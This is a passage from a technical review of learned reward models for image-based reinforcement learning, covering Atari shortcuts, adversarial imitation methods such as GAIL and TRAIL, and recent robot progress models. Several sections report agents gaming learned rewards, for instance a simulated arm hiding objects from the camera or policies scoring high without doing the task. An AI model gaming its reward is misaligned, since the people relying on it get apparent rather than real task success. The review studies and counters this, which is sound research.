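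The Seaquest result is clear evidence of a shortcut in a visual reward model, but the cue was the score display rather than a colour or texture. This cue also has little to do with an agent's learning, because the displayed score changes with each point whether a beginner or an expert is playing. Michaud and colleagues used only an expert's rollouts, so they could not have found a cue that changes as the agent learns, like the worn finger pads.

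### What the wrong rewards did to the policies

Michaud and colleagues trained Atari policies for 10 million time steps, some on the true reward and some on the learned one. All the reward models had been trained with the score visible. The table gives each policy's return under the true reward. The last column divides the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by the return of the policy trained on the true reward.

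| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Policies trained on the learned reward did about as well as the others in the gridworld, but not in Seaquest. The two Seaquest policies trained on the learned reward scored 540 and 712, which Michaud and colleagues call "somewhat comparable". Both are far below the comparison score of 1,746.

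This gap is hard to attribute to the shortcut. The Breakout model relied on the ball and did no better, relative to the true reward, than the Seaquest model did with its display intact. Removing the display reduced the Seaquest policy's return by 24% when it trained on the learned reward, but by 47% when it trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display. Part of that loss may have come from removing the display from the policy's own view of the screen, or results may vary a lot between training runs. The table gives only one figure per condition, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

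The gridworld and Atari results both show that a change in a reward model's output need not harm the policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried to remove some of the irrelevant differences before drawing a reward. They used a known result about potential shaping, which changes a reward $r$ to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

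Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained from $\Phi$ on entering, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Jenner and Gleave searched for the $\Phi$ that made the reward as simple as possible, for instance by making most of the reward's values close to zero.

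The method worked well on a simple gridworld reward that had been deliberately complicated. Rewards learned from preferences still looked noisy afterwards, which suggests that they contained real errors and not just harmless shaping. The method was tested on gridworlds and a simple car-control task, so it is unclear how much it would help with a reward computed from game pixels.

### Rewards learned from a learner's rollouts

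Another group of Atari models is closer to the case of an agent that improves over time. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked recordings. For each game, Brown and colleagues saved checkpoints of an agent while it trained on the true reward, recorded 12 full episodes and ranked them by score. They trained the reward model on pairs of clips, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as models trained on human preferences, and then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

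They covered the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't learn from, say, the number of digits in the score. They also covered other indicators, including the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the car's race position in the driving game Enduro. To make their occlusion maps, they replaced patches of 3 by 3 pixels with the background colour instead of blurring them. With the score covered, the Seaquest model relied on nearby enemies and the player's submarine. Its training data and labels differed from those of Michaud and colleagues' model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of covering the score. The Enduro model still gave some weight to the odometer, which remained visible.

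Breakout shows how the label affects what a model uses. The T-REX model put most of its weight on the remaining bricks and only some on the ball and paddle, whereas the model trained to predict each point had relied on the ball. Predicting whether a point is about to be scored requires the ball's position, but the number of missing bricks can be enough to tell which of two clips comes from a better game. T-REX made the brick count even more useful by never starting the clip from the better game earlier than the clip from the worse one, so anything that builds up during a game tends to predict the ranking.

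In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), Saran, Zhang and colleagues found something similar in T-REX models trained on human play. In their Breakout example, the ordinary model did not focus on the ball. They then added a training penalty for weak network activity where a human player would look, and the new model focused on the ball. The penalty led to better policies in 15 of 20 games. But relying on bricks may be reasonable, since players score by clearing them. The original T-REX policy averaged 221.3 points in Breakout, although the best recording in its training data scored only 32.

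The closest case to a colour cue is Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a set of stairs. The image with the highest predicted reward came from the second level, where the stairs change from yellow to blue. An agent sees that level only after finishing the first, so its colours could serve as a sign of success. The map highlighted various stairs, but Brown and colleagues found it hard to interpret, and it can't show whether the model responds to a stair's colour, its position or the player's progress. A direct test would be to show the model the same positions with the two levels' colours swapped.

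An Atari game, unlike a robot's workspace, has no lamps or finger pads that change while the agent practises. Early and late rollouts differ only in what the player has done and how far it has got. These experiments can therefore reveal cues such as missing bricks and new levels, but not a change in the room that coincides with learning.

### Longer games as a cue

One cue, survival time, did come from the agent's improvement. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used the same 12 recordings per game to produce many possible reward functions instead of one, a method called Bayesian REX. While testing it on checkpoints of another agent playing the shooting game Beam Rider, they noticed that better checkpoints also survived longer. A reward that gave a little for every time step might therefore rank the checkpoints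 correctly without measuring how well they played.

In one test on Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored no points but lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. The best checkpoint scored 2,586.7 points and lasted 2,965 steps. Averaged over the possible reward functions, the predicted total reward was 102.5 for the idle policy and 57.6 for the checkpoint. The idle policy's total was higher because its game lasted about 34 times as long, although the checkpoint earned about 19 times as much predicted reward per step.

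The reward functions also responded to the quality of play. When a person recorded four games of exactly 1,000 steps each, ranging from good play to deliberately bad play, the average prediction ranked them correctly. The problem arose because Bayesian REX compared totals over whole episodes, where a small constant reward per step adds up to more in longer episodes. Between two clips of the same length, that constant cancels out.

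The spread among the reward functions was a useful warning about the idle policy in Beam Rider but was misleading in Breakout. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile of the predicted total was −1,557.1 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the best checkpoint. In Breakout, it was 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball and −370.2 for one that scored 401 points, probably because the recordings contained no play nearly that good. The researchers then added one episode from each of these two Breakout policies to the rankings, placing the first below the original 12 episodes and the second above them. The average prediction for the policy that never released the ball fell from 41.2 to −5.0, below the worst checkpoint's 0.7.

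Among these Atari studies, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* comes closest to training a reward model on its own policy's rollouts, because people or a simulated judge kept comparing new clips of the agent's play throughout training. The researchers covered the score with a black background so the model couldn't infer the reward from it. They compared the model's predictions with the true reward but didn't map which pixels it used. When they froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, agents in three games learned to raise the predicted reward while their true scores fell. The score comparisons can't show whether these failures came from visual shortcuts or from other errors, such as badly timed rewards.

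## What happens when a reward model learns to tell expert recordings from the agent's own?

The Atari reward models learned from points, rankings or human choices, all of which give some information about how well the agent played. Adversarial imitation learning instead uses recordings of an expert doing the task. Its reward model is a discriminator, which learns to tell those recordings from the agent's, so each image is labelled only as the expert's or the agent's. The agent's own rollouts make up half of the training examples, and the discriminator keeps retraining as they change.

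### How a discriminator becomes a reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the standard version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Training starts with a fixed set of expert recordings and a policy that can't yet do the task. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm stores the resulting images. Then the discriminator $D$, which turns an image $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, trains to give high numbers to the expert's images and low numbers to the agent's:

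$$\underset{\text{expert images}}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\log D(s)\;+\;\underset{\text{agent images}}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\log\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

Training makes this sum as large as possible, which is the same as minimising a success classifier's cross-entropy, with "expert" in place of "success". Next, the policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R(s)=-\log(1-D(s))$$

An image that the discriminator scores at 0.9 receives a reward of 2.30, one at 0.5 receives 0.69, and one at 0.01 receives 0.01. The updated policy then produces new images and the cycle repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the agent's reward rises as the discriminator mistakes its images for the expert's, while the discriminator gets better at finding differences between the two. Ideally, those differences eventually disappear and $D$ outputs 0.5 for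 every image.

The task appears nowhere in these formulas. Let $p_E(s)$ and $p_A(s)$ be how common an image is among the expert's and the agent's recordings. With unlimited data, the best discriminator outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_A)$, so the reward becomes

$$R(s)=\log\left(1+\frac{p_E(s)}{p_A(s)}\right)$$

A discriminator that relies on the colour of the gripper can label every recording correctly. The mistake is using resemblance to the expert's recordings as a measure of how well the agent did.

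### Why success makes the reward worse

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why the problem grows as the agent improves. Before the agent learns to lift the block, its images differ from the expert's in many ways, including that the block is still on the table. Once the agent lifts the block too, the discriminator has to rely on whatever differences remain.

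The formula for the reward shows the same thing. Split the image again into $U$, which settles the task outcome, and a cue $Z$. If the two vary independently in each set of recordings, then

$$\frac{p_E(s)}{p_A(s)}=\frac{p_E(u)}{p_A(u)}\times\frac{p_E(z)}{p_A(z)}$$

As the agent improves, the factor for $u$ approaches 1, but the factor for $z$ doesn't change, because better lifting doesn't affect the gripper's colour.

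In an invented example, the block is in the air in half of the expert's images. The expert's gripper is pale and the agent's is dark, and the colour gives odds of 99 to 1 that an image of the dark gripper isn't the expert's. These are the rewards from the best possible discriminator:

| Share of agent's images with block in the air | Gripper colours | Reward, block in the air | Reward, block on the table | Difference |
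|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | same | 3.93 | 0.41 | 3.52 |
| 1% | different | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 45% | same | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 45% | different | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

When the grippers match, the reward difference shrinks as the agent catches up, which is fine because the agent has less left to learn. The colour cue is the same in every image the agent produces, so it can't make a failure outscore a success, as the new lamp in the earlier example could. But it divides the reward difference by about 9 early on and by 50 later. A perfect learner could follow a difference of 0.002, but the ordinary errors of a real discriminator would probably obscure it.

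Żołna and colleagues consider the problem especially hard when the agent cannot control the cue, as with overall brightness or the starting positions of objects. An agent that can control the cue may pursue it instead of the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by the landscape. A camera operator guided by its output might end up filming scenery with no animal in it.

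### A different gripper and two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested the idea on simulated Jaco and Sawyer robot arms. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm by hand. The discriminator received single camera frames and no actions. The simulator awarded one point for each time step in which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode, but the researchers used these points only to evaluate the imitation agents.

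In one test, the researchers gave the expert's gripper a different shade from the agent's, to imitate the scratches and wear a real robot picks up after the demonstrations are recorded. GAIL became worse at lifting a block, even though the training images varied randomly in brightness, contrast and saturation. The researchers' own method, TRAIL, still lifted the block and outperformed the human expert. The test resembles the case of the worn finger pads, except that the gripper's shade distinguished the expert from the agent from the start of training.

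Another test kept the grippers identical and added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The table gives the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs. The GAIL agents here also used early stopping, one of TRAIL's two remedies.

| Task | Random changes to training images | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | yes | 165 | 155 |
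| Lift a block | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | no | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks present, the GAIL discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and classifying any other layout as the agent's. Generic limits on a discriminator can't easily prevent this, because it must detect block positions in order to reward lifting. GAIL still failed with the extra blocks when the researchers added spectral normalisation, a standard limit on how sharply a network's output can change.

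Two checks support the memorisation account. When the researchers started the agent's training episodes from the layouts in the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use layout to identify the agent, and GAIL with early stopping did much better. They also recorded 25 further demonstrations that were not used in training. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations near 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it misclassified competent human behaviour as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator gave both groups similar scores. New demonstrations recorded with the same gripper would not reveal whether a discriminator relies on the gripper's colour.

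To test a perfect shortcut, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame. On plain lifting, the agent still reached about half of TRAIL's reward. It could learn something because its memory included the expert's demonstrations, which carried the reward of 1. With the extra blocks present, the agent averaged less than 5 points out of 200.

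Cues also seem to arise when nobody adds them on purpose. On four tasks with no deliberate difference between the expert's recordings and the agent's, including stacking and insertion, TRAIL reached the expert's level while plain GAIL mostly failed. Żołna and colleagues attribute the gap to less obvious cues, such as the positions of other objects.

### Frames that the discriminator must fail to separate

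TRAIL's main remedy uses two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of agent images, chosen to differ only in features irrelevant to the task. The first 10 frames of each episode work well because the arm has hardly moved and neither the expert nor the agent has begun the task. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the agent's, it must be using those irrelevant features.

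Let $G$ be the ordinary GAIL objective on a batch of images, and let $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ be images from the two constraining sets. The TRAIL discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

The bracket equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining images correctly, and 0 otherwise. While it equals 1, training pushes the discriminator to misclassify them, which makes it unlearn the cue. This pressure stops once accuracy drops below chance. In the two tasks where the researchers varied the number of early frames, 1 to 20 worked well, and performance gradually fell beyond that, presumably because later frames begin to show the task.

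The other remedy is to keep the agent's successes out of the discriminator's training data. The algorithm restarts an episode when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for 10 steps in a row. A lifted block then appears mainly in the expert's recordings, so it still helps distinguish the expert from the agent. Cutting every episode at the same step could also work, but the best step differed between tasks. Early stopping on its own failed completely on the insertion task.

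Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that TRAIL's advantage depends on the designer knowing something about what is irrelevant, and that suitable image sets could be difficult or impossible to build if conditions keep changing. They nevertheless write in their conclusion that TRAIL needs no knowledge of potential spurious associations. The claims are compatible if "knowledge" means a list of cues, since the designer must choose images in which only cues differ but doesn't have to name a cue such as gripper colour in advance. The first 10 frames of an episode would show a new lamp or a worn finger pad, but not a cue that appears only once the arm is moving, such as a human operator's habit of pausing before each grasp.

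The table also shows that constraining sets aren't enough by themselves. Without random changes to the training images, TRAIL's reward with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10, possibly because a discriminator can still memorise the 100 demonstrations from their later frames, which the constraint doesn't cover.

### Treating the agent's successes as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, attribute the problem to the labels. GAIL trains the discriminator to score everything from the agent as low as possible. This is reasonable while the agent mostly fails, but a competent agent's recordings include successes, and training pushes the discriminator to find some basis for scoring those low too. Xu and Denil propose treating the expert's recordings as examples of success and the agent's as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. The discriminator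 then becomes a kind of success classifier, like those engineers train on robot video, but nobody has to label the rollouts.

Their loss estimates the error on failures without knowing which images are failures. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the agent's images show success and look like the expert's. Write $R^0$ for the average loss on a set of images when the label is "failure", and $R^1$ for the average loss when it is "success". The agent's images are a mixture, so subtracting the successful part leaves the failures:

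$$(1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures})=R^0(\text{agent})-\eta\,R^0(\text{expert})$$

The full loss, using a method that Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017, is

$$L=\eta\,R^1(\text{expert})+\max\big(-\beta,\;R^0(\text{agent})-\eta\,R^0(\text{expert})\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a small tolerance.

As an example with $\eta=0.5$, suppose an outcome discriminator outputs 0.9 for a success and 0.1 for a failure, whoever made the recording, and a source discriminator outputs 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 for the agent. The ordinary loss, with equal weight on expert and agent images, is 0.65 for the outcome discriminator and 0.11 for the source discriminator, so training favours the source discriminator. In the new loss, the estimated error on failures is $1.20-1.15=0.05$ for the outcome discriminator, which is correct, and $0.11-1.15=-1.05$ for the source discriminator.

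No real error can be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of overfitting. Whenever the estimate falls below $-\beta$, the algorithm reverses that part of the training, raising the scores of the agent's images and lowering the expert's, until the estimate is back above $-\beta$.

Xu and Denil tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and on a Jaco arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack cubes. The reward models took pixels as input, while the policies received exact positions and so couldn't be misled directly by an image. Every method did well on the walker. On lifting, the new loss brought the policy close to the expert's level and beat GAIL. On stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible result. During training on the lifting task, the GAIL discriminator classified fewer and fewer unseen expert recordings as successes, while the new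 discriminator kept classifying all of them as successes.

$\eta$ is a weak point of the method. The true share of successes rises as the agent learns, but the researchers fixed $\eta$ at 0.5 after a search. The discriminator labeled everything a failure when $\eta$ was too low and a success when it was too high. The loss also controls only how many of the agent's images count as successes. Xu and Denil note that which images those are depends on what is easy for the network to learn. A discriminator could therefore reach the right share by sorting the rollouts by lamp.

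The subtraction also assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's, which would be false if their grippers were different colours. In one experiment, the irrelevant objects were deliberately given different shapes in the expert's and the agent's scenes. The new loss still did better than the ordinary one, so it seems to tolerate some violation of this assumption.

### Reward delusion is the opposite error

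A supervised reward model learns from images with reward labels, which cover only some of the situations an agent can reach. In other situations, the model may greatly overestimate the reward, and the policy learns to reach those situations. Xu and Denil call this reward delusion. An overfitted GAIL discriminator has the opposite fault and gives the agent a low reward whatever it does.

The supervised reward models learned from recordings of a separate policy at several checkpoints, from random movement to full competence. Agents then exploited them. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the object and kept collecting reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

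To prevent this, Xu and Denil trained a second network, with the same loss, to recognise images that resemble the labelled ones, and set the reward to zero for all others. On lifting, policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. In the dropped-object example, the reward fell to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. The check protects against unfamiliar images, but if a new lamp appears throughout the labelled recordings, images containing it would pass, and the reward model could still rely on the lamp.

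### A penalty for cues that come and go

Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried to discourage the discriminator from using cues without choosing constraining sets. They assume that the training data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators or rollouts from different rounds of policy training. A feature that really matters should predict the label equally well in all of them. They add a penalty to the discriminator's loss in each setting $e$:

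$$L^e+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L^e(w\cdot f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the discriminator's raw output, $w$ is a multiplier on that output, fixed at 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a cue is 95% reliable in one setting and 60% reliable in another, increasing $w$ would reduce the loss in the first and decreasing it would reduce the loss in the second. The derivative is then far from zero, and training shifts weight to features whose reliability varies less between settings.

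Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty on a two-dimensional navigation task and on simulated walking robots, using 10 expert recordings for each. With one training algorithm, the penalty raised GAIL's average return on a four-legged robot from 2,163 to 4,291, nearly matching the expert's 4,304. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, it raised the return from 942 to 2,353, far below the expert's 9,019. Results varied widely between runs. With another training algorithm, a more conventional penalty scored 4,118 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,788 for theirs. In the navigation task, the best GAIL result came without the penalty, although they describe its effect there as consistently positive.

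These discriminators received lists of numbers, and the paper leaves images to future work. Better returns also don't show that the penalty removed a particular cue. The penalty probably wouldn't have helped with the gripper's colour in Żołna and colleagues' test, because a colour that separates expert from agent equally well in every setting counts as a stable feature.

### Discriminator rewards in 2025 and 2026

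Newer image-based methods still have trouble when the expert's scene looks different from the agent's. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated agents to imitate videos whose lighting, colours, floor or background differed from the agents' own. Three methods that work on ordinary images scored low on most of these mismatches. A fourth, which trains its network to ignore random colour changes, averaged a score of 203 when all of these differed at once.

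Their own method removes static appearance before the discriminator or the policy sees anything. Each pixel records only whether its brightness has just changed by more than a threshold $C$:

$$\big|\log I_t-\log I_{t-1}\big|\ge C$$

Doubling the light doubles both brightnesses, which adds the same amount to both logarithms, so the change cancels out. This method averaged 898 with all the mismatches combined, close to the expert's score. But on a door-opening task with different lighting, it scored 111, compared with 150 for the method that used random brightness changes. It also discards information that some tasks need, such as the colour that distinguishes a ripe fruit from an unripe one.

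The researchers measured returns but didn't examine what the discriminators relied on. In their set-up, the expert's images reach the agent only through the discriminator, so the mismatch must have lowered performance through the reward. This is consistent with a shortcut based on appearance, but also with a more general problem. The image network was trained only on the agent's scenes, so its features for the expert's unfamiliar scenes may have been poor.

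Other recent robotics work removes the discriminator or gives it no images. *NIL* (2025) describes discriminators as prone to overfit quickly and replaces them with a direct comparison to generated video. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trains a robot policy that sees images, but its discriminator compares only the joint positions of a teacher robot and a student. An early version of the discriminator that also saw actions reached an accuracy of about 0.998 within a few steps, while the student's success rate was 25.4%, slightly below its starting point of 26.2%. Weaker discriminator training lowered the accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8 but did not improve the success rate. A later version reached 68.8% success after the researchers raised the policy's learning rate, so the discriminator was not the only obstacle.

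*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a robot version of Klask, a table game with a ball and magnetic pegs. When the researchers changed only the distance between peg and ball in expert data, the discriminator's output correctly rose as the peg came closer, but only from 0.50 to 0.52. The trained agent mostly stayed near the centre. The researchers suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two players by speed alone, since the agent's actions ranged up to 1.0 metres per second and the expert's only to 0.2. However, a discriminator using such a large difference would probably have been more accurate than the 55% to 60% reported.

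In image generation, a discriminator has been used to address a different fault, which resembles reward delusion. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on models of human preference, or of how well an image fits its prompt, learned to produce unrealistic artefacts that earned high scores. To counter this fault, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrained a preference model as a discriminator whenever the generator's images outscored a set of reference images. Human judges preferred the quality of the resulting images in 70% of comparisons with images from ordinary training on the same preference model.

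An image generator controls every pixel, so it can copy visual cues that a robot couldn't change. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, their generator started producing anime. They wanted that result, but the generator could pick up an unwanted palette or lighting style in the same way. Their usual references came from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so the discriminator could also have learned Qwen-Image's visual quirks. They didn't test which features the discriminator used.

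*RealGen* (2025) rewards an image generator for fooling detectors of synthetic images. One of these detectors responds mainly to frequency artefacts and noise patterns, so the generator could earn that part of the reward with changes that no viewer would notice. The reward also includes a detector of visible flaws, such as greasy skin and malformed hands, and a score for how well the image matches the prompt.

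## Do current reward models for robots judge the outcome or its appearance?

Reward models from 2025 and 2026 often give high scores to robot movements that look like success, even when the task fails. A robot can produce such movements, although it can't directly change the pixels in its camera image as an image generator can in its output. Rewarding these movements is a different fault from relying on a colour or a texture, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

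### What the training data let a model learn

Current models differ mainly in where their examples of failure come from. For example, WMPO's success classifier is trained to distinguish the last clip of a successful run from earlier clips of successful runs and from clips of real failures.

This choice of negatives weakens a cue such as a new lamp, because the earlier clips of a successful run have the same lighting as the last one. In the earlier lamp example, the 1,000 successful runs give 1,000 positive clips, 900 of them under the new lamp. If half of the 1,000 negatives come from successful runs and half from failed ones, 500 negatives are under each lamp, and a classifier that uses only the lamp is right 70% of the time instead of 90%. If the network still reads the block correctly 85% of the time, the optimal score for a late failure in which it reads the block correctly falls from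 0.61 to 0.24. The score for an early success rises from 0.39 to 0.53, just enough to count as a success.

The same choice strengthens cues that change towards the end of a run. If the arm always withdraws after placing an object, a withdrawn arm distinguishes the last clip from the earlier ones. Only the final clips of failed runs, where the arm may also have withdrawn, can train the classifier not to rely on this pose.

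ReWiND learns to predict progress from successful demonstrations. Each demonstration contains frames with both low and high progress labels, so a lamp that stays on throughout can't help tell them apart. A cue helps only if it changes during the demonstration or identifies the task. Identifying the task helps because ReWiND also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction.

Many newer reward models start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models on 45,000 robot episodes to score a whole episode from 1 to 5. Their main source, Open X-Embodiment, contains few failures, so they created failures from successful episodes by either replacing a video's instruction with a wrong or nearly right one, or cutting the video short and lowering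 its score.

Swapping instructions is a good way to stop a reward model from relying on scenery. The same video gets a high score with one instruction and a low score with another, so the images alone can't predict the score. A model could still learn which tasks usually go with which scenes, but that shortcut fails when the wrong instruction also suits the scene. Cutting a video short also leaves the scenery unchanged, but it removes the arm's final pose, which a model could use as a shortcut instead.

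Lee and colleagues chose progress scores after comparing them with success labels in a simulator. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. A reward model's accuracy on unseen episodes also correlated with the success of the policies trained on it, at 0.83. However, that correlation comes mostly from one kind of model at different stages of its training. It shows that a better-trained reward model helps, but doesn't establish that two equally accurate models are equally hard to exploit. On a real robot, their larger model trained better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's general robotics model, though human-provided rewards still worked better.

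### Elapsed time as a stand-in for progress

Progress labels usually come from the clock. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, take eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and label them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0, whatever is happening in them. A network that minimises the squared error on labels of this kind, as ReWiND's does, learns to predict the average label of the frames that look alike to it:

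$$R^*(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t}{T}\,\Big|\,o\right]$$

Anything visible that changes steadily during a demonstration therefore earns credit, whether or not it matters for the task. The robot's arm is an obvious candidate. When a robot puts a cup on a shelf, its arm reaches, lifts, moves across and withdraws in roughly the same order every time, and it covers far more pixels than the gap between the cup and the shelf.

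Suppose a network can estimate elapsed time from the cup's position with a typical error of 0.2, and from the arm's position with a typical error of 0.1. If the two errors are independent, the weighted average with the smallest squared error gives the cup a weight of 0.2 and the arm a weight of 0.8. The two estimates agree in every successful demonstration. But if the robot misses the cup and completes the motion anyway, the estimate from the cup is 0 and the estimate from the arm is 1, so the final frame scores 0.8.

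ReWiND's reversed videos don't remove this problem. Each frame keeps its original label when part of a video is reversed, so an arm near the shelf is still paired with a high label. Reversal does prevent the network from raising its score just because the video continues, for example by counting frames. It also supplies examples of a robot undoing its work, but robots more often fail by dropping, spilling or missing things. Tian and colleagues similarly object that altered videos of successes can't faithfully represent the failures that occur when a policy acts on its own.

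Value-order correlation, a common test of progress models, can't detect this shortcut. It measures how well a model's scores for the frames of an expert video match the frames' order in time, so a model that used only a clock in the corner of the image would get a perfect result.

A model trained on time labels doesn't necessarily learn to estimate elapsed time well. The progress model of Wu and colleagues missed the label by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.378 for the vision-language model they started from. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, always answering 0.5 would miss by only 0.273. The model therefore can't have had a very accurate cue to elapsed time. Even so, robot policies trained on data weighted by its scores did better than ordinary imitation on all four real tasks.

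### High scores during visible failures

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judges. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment. The second, Dopamine (also known as Robo-Dopamine), is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically generated progress labels. The third, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score frames without further training.

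The rollouts came from RoboArena, a project that runs several policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. A human evaluator, who doesn't know which policies are running, gives each rollout a score from 0 to 100. For every pair of rollouts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model gave a higher total to the one the human scored higher. The models agreed with the humans on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

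These totals sum the scores of all frames, so a longer rollout can collect more reward, as the idle policy did in Beam Rider. If the rollouts differed in length, some of the disagreement may have come from duration rather than misjudged images.

In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

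Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress that merely accompany success in their training data. The cup example would produce the same pattern. However, they didn't vary texture, colour or lighting while keeping the outcome the same, so the results are evidence that the models overrate apparent progress, not that they rely on texture. Some errors may also occur simply because a slight collision or a few spilled nuts can be hard to see. A related objection is that cameras don't record force or touch, but Tian and colleagues reply that humans can judge these rollouts without such measurements.

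They then tested whether examples of failure would help. They used GVL because it can take examples in its prompt without retraining. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up or pushing objects, where failures are easy to see. The harder tasks needed frame-by-frame rewards for the failed rollouts as well, which improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

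The labels for those frames came from GVL rather than from people. GVL scored each pair of rollouts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and used the worse rollout's scores as the example. The examples came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, so the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

### Reward without success

Giving too much credit for progress does more damage when a policy trains on the scores. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to detect success without fine-tuning it. In pick-and-place tasks, the model often classified attempts as successful as soon as the robot picked up the object. In a simulated nut assembly task, the predicted reward rose during training but the policy never succeeded.

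They reduced such errors by having another vision-language model rewrite the task instruction. They tested each new version on clips cut from a few demonstrations, with this objective:

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

The small weight makes false successes count far more than missed ones. It also lets an instruction that rejects everything score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeated the search several times and kept the best result.

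Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, take a different approach and score changes between images instead of how advanced a single image looks. They train a network on successful videos to predict how the image features should change over the next half second. Call the predicted change $v$ and the actual change $u$. Before a further penalty for changes of the wrong size, the score is

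$$s=\cos(u,v)\;e^{-\left|\log\left(\|u\|/\|v\|\right)\right|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. The other factor is 1 when the changes are equally large and 0.5 when one is twice as large as the other. A robot that stalls near the goal therefore gets a low score, even if the scene looks almost finished. Subtracting one image's features from another's should also remove part of any constant cue, such as a lamp, although the lamp is still present in the input to the network that predicts $v$.

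Zhang and colleagues trained policies in a simulator to close a drawer and a microwave. With Dream2Reward as the reward model, the policies came close to full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. On the microwave task, the 20% of checkpoints with the highest predicted reward had a true success rate of 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine. The Robo-Dopamine policies had found ways to earn reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Robo-Dopamine can combine several camera views, but it had only one here.

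Their evidence on real robots is harder to interpret. They collected 400 recordings and measured how often a random success got a higher average score than a random failure (AUROC, where chance is 0.5). Dream2Reward reached 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and Robo-Dopamine only 0.41. Many failed rollouts came close to the goal before the robot dropped the object or stalled, and the progress models' scores often stayed high afterwards.

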